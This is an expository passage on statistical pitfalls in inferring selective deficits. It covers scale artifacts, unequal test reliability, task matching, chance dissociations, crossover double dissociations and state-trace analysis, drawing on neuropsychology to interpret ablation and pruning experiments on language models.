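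Damage lowered accuracy on arithmetic by more than five times as much as on spelling. The two losses are equal in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because damage divided the odds of a correct answer by nine on both tests. Log-odds rises with accuracy, so converting the scores preserves their ranking within each test, but it removes the interaction.

Log-odds can mislead too. In the earlier example with noise of 3, the small-margin test lost 24 percentage points and the large-margin test lost 10. In log-odds the order reverses, with losses of 2.7 and 8.2. On a third scale, the mean margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins, both tests lost 68 per cent. This scale correctly shows equal damage, but we know that only because the example states how the damage works. With a real model, a researcher would have to find that out.

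Rohrer and Arslan (2021) produced a similar reversal with simulated data on a mentoring programme for employees. The programme cut the quit rate from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote workers and from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among on-site workers. It therefore helped on-site workers more in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but remote workers more in log-odds or as a proportional reduction (76 against 30 per cent). Rohrer and Arslan advise choosing the scale to suit the question. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should count resignations. Likewise, someone deciding whether to use a compressed model should count wrong answers, although that count does not measure how much an underlying ability has changed.

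An interaction survives every such change of scale if it involves a crossover, meaning that the order of two conditions reverses. A curve that always rises can stretch or shrink a difference but can't change which of two scores is higher. A true ceiling can turn a difference into a tie but can't reverse it, apart from chance error.

This rule needs care when applied to dissociations, because Loftus assumed that one curve converts memory into accuracy in all conditions. That is reasonable for the same memory test after different delays, but two different tasks can each have their own performance/resource curve, so a sceptic may rescale them separately. In the previous section's within-system double dissociation, system A scored 95 on Task I and 70 on Task II, while system B scored 19 and 30. Regrading Task II alone, so that 70 becomes 96 and 30 becomes 10, reverses the pattern, making A better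 on Task II and B better on Task I. A beats B on both tasks under any regrading, so only comparisons between systems on the same task are safe.

If damage lowers one score and leaves another exactly where it was, no rescaling can make the two losses equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues still call such cases borderline, because they depend on showing that a difference is zero, and small differences are very hard to detect near the ceiling or near chance. At a noise level of 1, for example, the score on the large-margin test falls from 99.997 to 99.8 per cent. On 200 questions, that is about half an extra error on average, and many researchers would describe the ability as spared.

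Wagenmakers and colleagues also examined how many psychologists knew about this, 33 years after Loftus's article. None of the 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks they checked contained a warning. They then tested 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, including 19 professors. Each person saw graphs of imaginary results, each with a conclusion about an underlying mental process. Only four people recognised that the removable interaction depended on the scale.

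In the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 statistically significant interactions of the simplest type, with two conditions on each side. Only four were crossovers that survive any rescaling. The largest group consisted of borderline cases, and none of the articles cited Loftus. The proportion may be different elsewhere, since this was one journal in a field where young and old groups often differ in overall level.

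A statistically significant interaction can still be an artifact of the scale, because the usual tests assume the scale is appropriate. *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) discusses a study of whether traumatic experiences change the link between genetic risk and major depression. The interaction was significant when the researchers modelled the probability of depression directly, but not when they used log-odds. In the paper's simulations, linear models often produced false interactions when a yes-or-no outcome had one answer much more common than the other, or when a scale cut off high scores. Benchmark answers are marked right or wrong, and near the ceiling most are right, so an analysis of benchmark scores in that range runs the same risk.

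### How a scoring rule sets the scale

Researchers report accuracy on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, but each benchmark's scoring rule defines it differently, so the scales differ even before anyone damages the model. The usual rule for MMLU compares the letter the model gives with the correct one. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the model assigns a probability to the full text of each option, and the scoring program picks the highest after adjusting for length. A GSM8K word problem counts as right if the model's written solution ends in the correct number.

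Margins also depend on the scoring rule. Dutta and colleagues measured a model's average lead over the second-best option in plain probabilities rather than logarithms. When Llama2-70b was right, its lead averaged 0.758 on MMLU and 0.131 on the easier part of ARC. The difference more likely reflects the different ways of scoring the options than a model that barely knew the answers to simple science questions, so comparing margins across tests requires a common rule.

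Exact match is the harshest common rule. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) defines it as a score of 1 if an answer is identical to the reference, character for character, and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Bobby Vinton", both "Vinton" and "The singer was Bobby Vinton" score 0. Small errors also build up over a long answer, as they do over the steps of a word problem.

Many tests also require a template, such as a fixed phrase before the final answer, so that a program can find the answer. The score then depends on both the ability and the format. Suppose that damage lowers the share of questions a model can solve from 80 to 70 per cent, and the share of its outputs that follow the template from 100 to 60 per cent. If the two failures are independent, the score drops from 80 to 42 per cent. On a multiple-choice version that compared the probabilities of the options, and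 so needed no template, the score would drop only from 80 to 70 per cent. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for a dissociation between solving problems and recognising solutions. Recording template failures separately would reveal the error.

Scoring rules were central to a debate about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the suddenness comes from the choice of measure, because all-or-nothing scoring can turn gradual progress into a jump. For example, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the ability to unscramble words appears abruptly under exact match, but under token edit distance, which gives credit for partly correct answers, it improves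 steadily at first and then levels off. The debate concerned abilities gained through training, but a sudden loss of ability raises the same question about scoring.

A smoother measure can still be a poor one. The same paper criticises edit distance because it hardly separates easy questions from hard ones and has little relation to whether the model gets the word right. All-or-nothing scoring also doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports three tasks on which performance still jumped under measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* replaced accuracy on MMLU with the probability of the correct choice, and performance still began to improve at a particular threshold.

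*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored each answer by the model's prediction error on its worst token. This measure is continuous but stays close to exact match, which one wrong token is enough to fail. The researchers trained models to add numbers, starting from different random settings, and the scores still fell into separate clusters. A sudden loss in a damaged model is worth rescoring with a continuous measure too. If the loss disappears, the scoring rule probably produced it. If it remains, the task may have a steep performance/resource curve, in which case a single shared resource can still explain the loss.

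## Unequal reliability and sensitivity, and the attempt to match tasks

People with schizophrenia do worse than healthy people on almost every mental test. To find specific deficits, psychologists therefore looked for the tests on which patients fell furthest behind, but their findings often contradicted each other. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall that a seminar with graduate students led them to suspect that some of these findings, including their own, reflected only the patients' general difficulty with tests. The same suspicion applies to damaged language models, since a heavily pruned model is also worse at nearly everything.

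### Why a more discriminating test shows a larger deficit

Discriminating power is how well a test's scores separate more able systems from less able ones. A test on which every system gets full marks has none. In *Problems in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficit* (1973), Chapman and Chapman argued that when a group is worse at everything, differences in discriminating power between tests can make its deficit look selective. They thought such artifacts made the results unclear in most of the several dozen studies of selective deficits published each year.

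The argument follows from classical test theory, which treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error. Cooper, Gonthier and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition*, define a test's reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = σ_T²/σ_X²,

where σ_T is the standard deviation of the true scores and σ_X that of the observed scores.

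Suppose intact systems' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on two tests, but the reliability is 0.90 on Test I and 0.40 on Test II. The observed variance is 100 on both tests, so the true scores have a variance of 90 on Test I and 40 on Test II, or standard deviations of 9.5 and 6.3 points. If a damaged group's true ability is one of these standard deviations lower on each test, its mean score is 9.5 points lower on Test I and 6.3 points lower on Test II, because random errors average out across the group. The deficit looks about 50% larger on Test I, even though the damage was not selective.

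More generally, a deficit of *d* standard deviations of true ability lowers the average score by *d* × σ_X × √reliability. In this example, Test II's low reliability shrinks the deficit in points because its true scores vary less. If Test II had the same true scores as Test I but more random error, the group would lose 9.5 points on both tests. The standardised deficit (the loss divided by the standard deviation of the observed scores) would still be smaller on Test II, at 0.63 against 0.95.

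Question difficulty matters separately. In the next table, damage lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question, which divides the odds by about 2.7.

| Questions on the test | Intact (per cent) | Damaged (per cent) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of middling difficulty (50 per cent correct) | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| Half very easy (95), half very hard (5) | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| All very easy (95) | 95 | 87 | 8 |

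The first two tests have the same average difficulty, and an intact model scores 50 per cent on both. Damage lowers the score on the first by more than four times as many points as on the second, because it has little effect on questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. This is why Chapman and Chapman associated the largest deficits with questions of medium difficulty, and why two tests with equal average scores can still be badly matched.

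Adding more questions of the same kind to a test makes the score less noisy but does not change the expected percentage of correct answers, before or after damage. At about 70 per cent correct, the standard error is about 10 points on a 20-question test and about 3 points on a 200-question test. If damage lowers both scores by 10 points, the loss is clear on the long test but easy to dismiss as chance on the short one. A researcher who concludes from this that one ability is impaired and the other spared has mistaken a difference in test length for a difference between the abilities.

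### Matching tasks on intact systems

Chapman and Chapman proposed building tests with equal discriminating power before comparing the groups. They advised matching the tests on reliability, the shape of the score distribution, and the mean, variance and shape of the item difficulty distribution. Researchers should do this matching with healthy people alone, because choosing questions on which the patients scored equally would remove any selective deficit the patients really had.

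For language models, a researcher could give a large pool of questions from a grammar benchmark and an arithmetic benchmark to, say, 40 intact models, and measure each question's difficulty by the share of models that answer it correctly. The researcher would then pair grammar questions with arithmetic questions of equal difficulty, and check that the two resulting tests are equally reliable and produce the same spread of scores across the models. Both tests need the same scoring rule and the same chance of a correct guess. The researcher would damage a model only after these steps, and would choose one that was not among the 40.

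A single intact model cannot supply these figures. It has one score on each test, so there is no variance between systems from which to compute reliability. If it always picks its most likely answer, it will also give the same answers on every run, which makes it look perfectly consistent even though another sample of questions could produce a different score.

Choosing questions this way introduces a new error, regression to the mean. Suppose the pool of grammar questions averages 90 per cent correct and the arithmetic pool 50 per cent, and the researcher keeps only questions that 70 per cent of the models answered correctly. Many of the chosen grammar questions seemed harder than they are because the models happened to do badly on them, and many of the chosen arithmetic questions seemed easier than they are because the models happened to do well. If 60 per cent of the variance in measured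 difficulty is real within each pool, the expected scores with new models are 90 − 0.6 × 20 = 78 per cent for grammar and 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62 per cent for arithmetic, a gap of 16 points even when the models are undamaged.

To catch this, the researcher should test the chosen questions on fresh intact models and use those scores as the baseline. Measuring difficulty with more models and choosing pools with closer averages also reduce the error.

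### Objections to matching

Equal discriminating power removes only one source of misleading results. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, list two others. Groups may differ in how familiar they are with the materials or the task, and a deficit in one ability may really be a deficit in some broader or narrower ability. For example, a language model's training data may include thousands of questions in one benchmark's format and hardly any in another's. A model that fails at logic puzzles after an ablation may only have lost the ability to process the word "not", and no statistic computed from the scores would show this.

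Knight and Silverstein (2001) made a more fundamental criticism in *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies*. They argued that changing a task until its statistics match another's inevitably changes the mental processes it measures. For instance, a researcher might make easy grammar questions as hard as arithmetic by adding rare words and long sentences, but the questions would then also test vocabulary and memory.

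Knight and Silverstein also cited evidence that changing a test's reliability can either increase or decrease how well it separates two groups. Suppose that two groups differ by 10 points on a test whose true scores and errors each have a variance of 50. The test's reliability is 0.50, and the groups differ by one standard deviation. Adding material on which people vary widely but the two groups do equally well on average might raise the true-score variance to 150. Reliability then rises to 0.75, but the difference between the groups falls to 0.7 standard deviations. Matching tests on reliability therefore doesn't guarantee that they are equally sensitive to the deficit under study.

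Their alternative is to design tasks around a theory of the process, so that a specific deficit should produce a pattern of results that a general one would not. Cooper and colleagues describe one such task, a test of attention called the AX-CPT. People see letters in pairs and press one button if an X follows an A, and another for any other pair. Because most pairs are A then X, people who keep the A in mind prepare for an X and often make a mistake when a different letter follows. Someone who can't keep the first letter in mind should make fewer of these mistakes, but more when an X follows a letter other than A. A general deficit should increase both kinds of error.

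A similar test of a language model could use passages that contradict well-known facts, such as one in which somebody other than Bobby Vinton sings "Roses Are Red". A model that has lost the fact should answer from the passage more often, since it no longer stores a name that conflicts with the false one. Damage that made the model worse at everything would not produce that improvement.

Researchers can also vary one property of a task in small steps. *Windows to the soul* recommends that vision researchers do this by measuring psychometric functions, which relate performance to a property of an image, such as its contrast. A shallow curve suggests inconsistent performance, which could reflect poor attention rather than poor vision. With a language model, a researcher could lengthen sums one digit at a time and see whether errors increase with length or are equally common at every length.

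Strauss (2001) defended matching in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*. Strauss argued that researchers can match tests while keeping them valid, and that matching is often still necessary because without it, researchers mistake differences in sensitivity for specific deficits. Knight and Silverstein's process-oriented design avoids this problem only when a theory makes a distinctive prediction, and many damage experiments on language models start with two benchmarks and no such theory. When there is one, their design seems better than matching, partly because researchers can easily write thousands of new test questions for a model.

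### Measuring discriminating power

In 1978 Chapman and Chapman proposed a simpler measure of discriminating power, the variance of a test's true scores. This equals the test's reliability multiplied by the variance of its observed scores. Researchers can use the measure even when they can't match two tests, because a larger deficit on the less discriminating test is hard to explain as an artifact.

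*Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* applies this measure to the AX-CPT and the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. People with schizophrenia had specific deficits on the AX-CPT but did relatively well on the Stroop test. True score variance was 2.74 on the critical AX-CPT trials, where an X follows a letter other than A, and 15.76 on the Stroop trials where word and ink colour conflict. A general deficit should therefore have shown up mainly on the Stroop test.

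The argument depends on how well true score variance measures discriminating power. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) reports a simulation in which two groups of known ability took free-answer and forced-choice tests that varied widely in difficulty, reliability, observed variance and number of items. True score variance explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in the simulated ability scores, a correlation of about 0.3, and how well it worked depended on those same test properties. Two tests with the same true score variance may therefore still differ in discriminating power. This makes the artifact harder to rule out, so the studies that Chapman and Chapman criticised remain open to their objection.

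A test's discriminating power also varies from one population to another. Cooper and colleagues correlated AX-CPT scores with scores on a memory test in people with schizophrenia and in healthy volunteers. All 12 correlations were higher among the patients. But the volunteers scored higher on the AX-CPT and varied less, which leaves less room for a correlation, so the results don't necessarily mean that attention and memory are more closely linked in schizophrenia. In earlier studies, the reliability of the AX-CPT's rarer trials was around 0.70 or higher in patients and below 0.60 in healthy young adults.

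Tests that match in healthy people may not match in patients, which is a problem for Chapman and Chapman's advice to match tests in healthy people alone. Likewise, an intact language model can have equal scores on two tests but much larger answer margins on one, so we can't tell from the scores alone which task is more fragile.

Researchers studying models can partly solve this problem in a way that was never possible with patients. They can add random noise to many copies of a model and choose questions from both tasks that fail at the same rate as the noise increases. If disabling a particular set of attention heads then harms one task much more than the other, a general difference in fragility is less likely to explain the result. Researchers can't use the same questions to test whether noise itself affects the two tasks differently, because they chose the questions to remove that difference.

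### Living things and objects

Researchers studying whether brain damage can selectively impair the naming of living things commonly use drawings in which the living things tend to be less familiar, have rarer names and look more complicated than the nonliving things. Funnell and Sheridan (1992) and Stewart, Parkin and Hunkin (1992) described patients whose apparent difficulty with living things disappeared when researchers controlled for such differences, especially familiarity.

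Other cases survived. Farah, Meyer and McMullen (1996) collected hundreds of naming attempts from each of two patients.

| Patient | Living things named | Objects named |
|---|---|---|
| MB | 159 of 475 (33 per cent) | 633 of 825 (77 per cent) |
| LH | 247 of 475 (52 per cent) | 694 of 825 (84 per cent) |

Farah and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of category with properties such as familiarity and visual complexity held constant, rather than discarding pictures until the two categories matched. The difference between living things and objects remained. Bunn, Tyler and Moss (1998) used a matched subset with another patient, JBR. On a large set of drawings, he named 25 of 97 living things and 93 of 160 objects. On the matched drawings, he named 3 of 24 living things and 12 of 24 objects, so the gap was no smaller.

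Familiarity also can't explain why some patients are worse at naming objects than living things. There is about one such patient for every five who have trouble with living things, but there should be none if objects are simply easier to name. But matching can change which category is normally easier. When healthy people see living things and objects matched for familiarity and similar properties, they often name the living things faster and more accurately, so a patient with the same bias might seem to have trouble with objects. Turnbull and Laws (2000) studied a patient, SM, who was worse at naming objects on matched sets of pictures and worse at naming living things on unmatched sets.

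Critics can always propose another variable to match, and one later study matched its pictures on 17 variables. After so much matching, the remaining pictures may no longer represent their categories. This is especially true of objects, because researchers have to pick unusually unfamiliar or complicated ones to match the animals. A set of objects without cups, chairs and spoons is a poor basis for conclusions about how the brain stores knowledge of objects. Matching grammar items to arithmetic items could similarly leave a test of trivial sums and bizarre sentences.

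Small matched sets also have little power to detect a real difference. If a patient can name 40 per cent of living things and 60 per cent of objects in general, a test with 24 of each will give a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. A deficit that stops being significant after matching may have been due to familiarity, or the researcher may have discarded too many pictures to detect it. The size of the gap before and after matching is therefore more informative than whether it is significant. Farah and colleagues avoided this loss of power by running a regression on all the pictures, but a regression can adjust only for properties that someone has measured, and only as well as they were measured.

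### How chance produces dissociations

Small tests can also create dissociations. Suppose that 50 damaged copies of a model each take two tests of 10 questions, and that every copy has a 50 per cent chance of answering any question correctly. A copy's two scores will differ by at least four questions about 12 per cent of the time, so about six copies will appear to have a selective loss. There is a 90 per cent chance that at least one copy will score at least four questions higher on the first test and at least one other will score at least four higher on the second. Such a pair would be a within-system double dissociation, and nearly always a crossover double dissociation too, even though all 50 copies have the same abilities. With 100 questions per test, a gap of 40 percentage points would almost never occur by chance.

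More comparisons produce more false alarms. If no real differences existed, testing each of Roll and colleagues' 2,528 lesions for one difference at the usual 5 per cent level would still produce about 126 significant results. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* uses a standard correction for 19 patients, requiring a *p*-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, for each patient to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5 per cent. The same correction for 2,528 lesions would require a *p*-value below about 0.00002, which small tests can rarely reach. Researchers could instead use one set of questions to find promising lesions and a fresh set to test them.

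How surprising a difference between scores on two tasks is depends on how strongly the tasks correlate. Bates and colleagues calculated how often dissociations would occur by chance if two tests had no correlation and scores followed a bell curve. If a dissociation means scoring above average on one test and below average on the other, half of all patients would have one. If it means scoring at least one standard deviation above average on one test and at least one below on the other, about 6 per cent would.

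They then examined real scores from a hospital in Rome. Among 157 patients with suspected language problems, scores for naming objects and naming actions correlated at 0.84. Only 20 patients met the loose definition, instead of the 79 expected without a correlation, and none met the strict one. Scores on two tests for neglect, a failure to notice one side of space, correlated at only 0.60, and 39 of 146 patients met the loose definition. The two tests for the same disorder therefore produced about twice as many dissociations as the two naming tests, which many researchers expected to show dissociations.

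Unreliable tests make this worse, because random error lowers the correlation between them. If two tests measure exactly the same ability with a reliability of 0.50 each, their scores will correlate at only 0.50. A third of the people who take them will be above average on one and below average on the other. With a reliability of 0.90, that share falls to about 14 per cent.

A difference between two scores also contains the random error of both, as *On the reliability and standard errors of measurement of contrast measures* (2008) notes. When the two tests have equal reliability and equal standard deviations,

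reliability of the difference = (reliability − *r*)/(1 − *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the tests. Two tests with a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.60 give a difference with a reliability of only 0.50. Benchmark scores often rise and fall together across models, so a contrast between two respectable benchmarks can be much noisier than either.

### Statistical criteria for a dissociation

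Bates and colleagues propose judging each patient by how unusual their pair of scores is, given the correlation between the tests. They plot one test against the other, draw an ellipse that should contain, for example, 90 per cent of patients, and look at those who fall outside it. With a correlation of 0.90, someone who scores 0.7 standard deviations above average on one test and 0.7 below on the other is very unusual, although neither score is extreme. Someone two standard deviations below average on both is much less unusual.

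If the scores follow the assumed distribution, about 10 per cent of patients will fall outside a 90 per cent ellipse whatever the reason for their scores, so falling outside it does not by itself indicate separate systems. For naming objects and actions, 10 of the 157 patients fell outside, compared with an expected 16. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that no definition is right for every purpose without outside evidence, such as the site of the injury or results on other tests.

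John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite developed criteria for identifying dissociations in single patients. The patient's score on one task must differ significantly from healthy people's scores, and the difference between the patient's scores on the two tasks must differ significantly from the differences that healthy people show. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* applies these criteria to people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces. Two participants had normal scores on tests with houses, cars and other objects, which many researchers would have taken as a dissociation between face and object recognition. Under the criteria, the difference between their face and object scores also had to differ significantly from the differences in healthy people, and the paper's conclusion was that face and object recognition were associated.

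A dissociation that meets both criteria is "classical" if the patient is impaired on only one of the tasks, and "strong" if the patient is impaired on both but more severely on one, as *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* explains.

Comparing a patient's raw scores with each other does not show whether the gap between them is abnormal, although Laws and Sartori (2005) report that more than two thirds of studies of category-specific deficits relied on such comparisons. In one group of people with Alzheimer's disease, a patient named 90 per cent of living things and 53 per cent of objects, a gap that was not unusual compared with those of healthy volunteers. Another patient named 30 per cent of living things and 32 per cent of objects, and counted as having a selective loss for living things. The volunteers scored near the ceiling, so neither classification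 is secure, but the size of the raw gap clearly did not determine them.

A simple version of the second test first expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the controls' average, *z*. It then calculates

*t* = (*z*_I − *z*_II)/√((2 − 2*r*)(*n* + 1)/*n*),

where *r* is the correlation between the two tasks among the controls and *n* is the number of controls. The term (*n* + 1)/*n* allows for the uncertainty of estimates from a small group. Crawford and Garthwaite's later test uses the same information and, according to *Contribution of cognitive and bodily navigation cues*, keeps false alarms under control with as few as five controls.

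Like any test of significance, these criteria guard against chance but not against a resource artifact.

### What takes the place of a control group

Researchers can compare a damaged model with its undamaged copy, but a single copy can't serve as a control group. The closest equivalent to a sample of healthy people would be many models of the same kind, each trained from a different random starting point. Training that many large models is usually too expensive, so researchers need other ways to estimate how much a difference could vary.

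One way to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between a model's losses on two tasks is to resample the questions. A computer draws a new test for each task at random from the original questions, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference, and does this thousands of times. Suppose a model loses 20 points on one 200-question test and 10 points on another, and no wrong answers turn right. Resampling would give a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 17 points for the 10-point difference. If several questions share a passage, the computer should draw them together, because their answers are not independent.

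Resampling the questions shows only whether the result would hold for other questions of the same kind. To find out whether it would hold for another lesion of the same kind, researchers need to repeat the damage with different random draws. Wang and Bagci used three draws per condition, which is enough to reveal gross instability but far too few to estimate a correlation between tasks. Wanda doesn't choose which weights to prune at random, but researchers can vary the sample of text it uses to choose them.

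Random lesions can also serve as the comparison group for a targeted one. They resemble the large group of unselected patients that Bates and colleagues recommend as a reference, because they show how two tasks usually decline together. Suppose 20 random ablations leave a model with an average of 70 per cent on grammar and 60 per cent on arithmetic, with standard deviations of 6 and 8 points. A targeted ablation leaves it with 68 per cent on grammar and 44 per cent on arithmetic, which are 0.33 and 2.0 standard deviations below those averages. If the two tasks have a correlation of 0.8 across the random ablations, the difference is significant (*t* is 2.6 and *p* is about 0.02). If the correlation is 0.2, *t* is only 1.3, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

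The random ablations must do about as much overall damage as the targeted one. Disabling the same number of components does not ensure this, as the 24 selected parameters in RoBERTa showed. If the random ablations barely affect the model, almost any effective ablation will look selective by comparison, including one that only moves the model down two unequal performance/resource curves.

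## The crossover double dissociation and why one resource cannot produce it

Two unequal performance/resource curves can explain any pair of scores from a single damaged system, however carefully a researcher has matched the tests, but not every set of scores from two damaged systems. If one system does better on the first task and the other does better on the second, no single resource can account for the results, provided that having less of the resource never improves performance.

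### Which scores to compare

Davies explains that the distinction between within-system and crossover double dissociations comes from Shallice. A within-system dissociation compares each patient's two scores, while a crossover dissociation compares the two patients on each task. For a crossover, patient A must do significantly better than patient B on Task I, and B significantly better than A on Task II.

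| System | Task I (per cent) | Task II (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 |
| B | 19 | 30 |
| C | 90 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 55 |

Systems A and B from the earlier example, which have 0.7 and 0.3 of one shared resource left, form a within-system double dissociation but not a crossover, because A beats B on both tasks. C and D form a crossover, because C beats D on Task I and D beats C on Task II. They don't form a within-system double dissociation, because both do better on Task I than on Task II.

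One resource can't produce the scores of C and D. To see why, suppose that it could. Let *r*_C and *r*_D be the amounts of the resource that C and D have left, and let *f* and *g* be the performance/resource curves for Task I and Task II, neither of which ever falls as the resource increases.

1. C beats D on Task I, so *f*(*r*_C) > *f*(*r*_D).
2. Since *f* never falls as the resource increases, C must have more of the resource: *r*_C > *r*_D.
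3. Since *g* never falls either, *g*(*r*_C) ≥ *g*(*r*_D), so D cannot beat C on Task II.

D beats C on Task II, so the two systems must differ in more than the amount of one resource. This doesn't establish that each task has its own module, since systems without separate modules can also produce crossovers.

HM and KF pass the test because HM could repeat six digits while KF often failed with two, but KF did far better at learning word pairs. This comparison doesn't depend on whether repeating six digits is harder than learning a word pair, or on either patient scoring normally on any task. Davies concludes that the crossover comparison is crucial for avoiding resource artifacts, and that requiring each patient's better score to be normal matters less.

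### Why the tasks need no matching

The proof relies only on comparisons between the two systems on the same task. One task can therefore be much easier than the other, have a different scoring rule or offer a better chance of a lucky guess, as long as both systems take the same two tests under the same rules. If a test has little discriminating power, a real lead on it may be too small to detect, but this does not turn the lead into a deficit.

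Changing the scale doesn't help a sceptic either. It can remove many other interactions, but D still scores higher than C on Task II under any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

Both systems should be damaged copies of the same model. Suppose that damage lowers model A's score on a free-answer test from 80 to 60 per cent and model B's from 60 to 50 per cent. A still scores higher, but B has kept more of its original score (83 per cent against 75), so which one did better depends on the measure. Different models may also have different performance/resource curves, and the proof assumes that both systems share the same ones.

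### What the scores must be like

Both leads have to be larger than chance would produce. C's lead of 10 points and D's lead of 15 are both significant on tests of 200 questions (*p* is about 0.005 and 0.002), but neither would be significant on tests of 50.

The risk of a false crossover depends on the curves. If two damaged models have exactly the same abilities, they will show significant leads in opposite directions only about once in 800 comparisons, at the usual 5 per cent level. But if one model really is much better on Task I, and the curve for Task II is flat in that range, the other model needs a chance lead only on Task II, which it will get about once in 40 comparisons. One hundred damaged models make 4,950 pairs, so searching them all could turn up more than 120 false crossovers. Anyone who finds a crossover this way should test the same pair again on fresh questions.

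A ceiling effect can hide a crossover but can't create one. Scores near chance are more misleading, because one badly damaged model may outscore another only by always choosing an answer letter that happens to be correct more often.

Some real crossovers are also uninteresting. Suppose A is better than B at solving both kinds of problem, but its damage has disrupted its ability to follow the answer template that Task II requires. B may then score higher on Task II. A single resource can't explain this result, but the second factor is only the ability to follow a template.

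### When damage improves a score

If the score on one task rises as the resource shrinks, a single process can imitate a crossover. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) makes the general point that two measures can move in opposite directions when one increases and the other decreases with the output of the same process.

The test with passages that contradict well-known facts could have this effect, since a model that has lost a fact should follow the false passage more often. Suppose the resource is the strength of a model's stored facts. A lightly damaged copy might score 70 per cent on recall and 50 per cent on questions about the false passages, while a more heavily damaged copy might score 40 and 75 per cent. Each copy scores higher than the other on one task, although only one quantity has changed.

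Damage sometimes helps real models. Some compressed models score higher than the originals. *When Less Language is More* (2025) reports that removing more of the language-specific components from QwQ-32B's internal processing improved its reasoning in most of the ten languages studied, but that removing too much could make a model's output less fluent. If a single ablation had both effects, a weak dose would leave the model more fluent and a strong dose would leave it better at reasoning, which would look like a crossover.

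Researchers can look for this problem by increasing each kind of damage in steps and checking whether either score ever rises. A crossover is much more convincing if neither does.

### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner's stricter pattern, reversed association, rules out a single process even when damage improves performance on one of the tasks. It requires at least three conditions. Both scores change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. In the false passages example, a third damaged copy could complete the pattern.

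| Damaged copy | Recall from memory (per cent) | Answering from a false passage (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 50 |
| Q | 40 | 75 |
| R | 20 | 45 |

P and Q show the crossover, while Q beats R on both tasks. Suppose one process produces all six scores, and the score on each task either always rises or always falls as that process gets stronger. Since Q's recall score lies between those of P and R, the process's strength in Q must lie between its strengths in P and R. Q's score on the false passages should then lie between 45 and 50 per cent, the scores of the other two. It is 75, so one such process can't explain the table.

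Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association appears only when the underlying processes can vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample in *Beyond Existence*. Performance on one task is the sum of two processes, *p*₁ + *p*₂, where *p*₂ = −*p*₁². The task score is then *p*₁ − *p*₁², which equals 0.16 when *p*₁ is 0.2, 0.25 when it is 0.5, and 0.16 again at 0.8. Performance rises and then falls as *p*₁ increases, even though *p*₁ completely determines *p*₂.

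Something similar could explain P, Q and R. Moderate damage might weaken the stored names that compete with the passage, and more of the same damage might also stop the model from reading the passage properly. Storing facts and reading would be two processes, but the amount of damage alone would determine how well both worked. The reversed association would correctly show that more than one process was involved, but not that damage could affect one and spare the other.

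Kadlec and van Rooij also worked out how the evidence needed to reject a single process depends on the assumptions. If stronger processes always improve performance, a crossover is enough and the third condition is unnecessary. Without that assumption, a researcher needs the reversed association. If performance on a task can improve and then get worse as a single process gets stronger, even a reversed association isn't enough.

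### State-trace analysis

Donald Bamber introduced state-trace analysis in 1979, and Stephens and colleagues used it to re-examine experiments on reasoning and category learning. It extends these comparisons to any number of conditions, such as different kinds and amounts of damage. Each condition is one point on a graph of scores on one task against scores on the other. If a single resource determines both scores, and more of it never lowers either score, the points should lie on one curve that never falls from left to right.

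Real scores contain random error, so some points will miss the curve even if the true scores lie on it. The researcher therefore finds the rising curve that fits the points best and measures how far they are from it. The researcher can then simulate many experiments in which the true scores lie on that curve, to see how often chance alone would scatter the points as widely. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* used a test of this kind on people's answers to questions about what others think, do and feel. A single rising curve fitted badly for each of the three pairs of question types, with *p*-values below 0.001 after correction for multiple tests.

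*State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) proves that a set of scores fits a single rising curve if and only if no two conditions form a crossover. The less obvious half is that scores without crossovers always fit such a curve. To prove it, we can treat the sum of the two scores in each condition as the amount of resource. If one condition had a higher total than another but a lower score on one task, the two would form a crossover. So without crossovers, neither score falls as the total rises, and the total works as a resource.

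In the earlier example with Tasks I and II, the totals are 195, 165, 145, 97, 49 and 25 as the resource shrinks, and neither score rises as the total falls. The total needn't correspond to anything inside the system to show that a single resource could have produced the scores.

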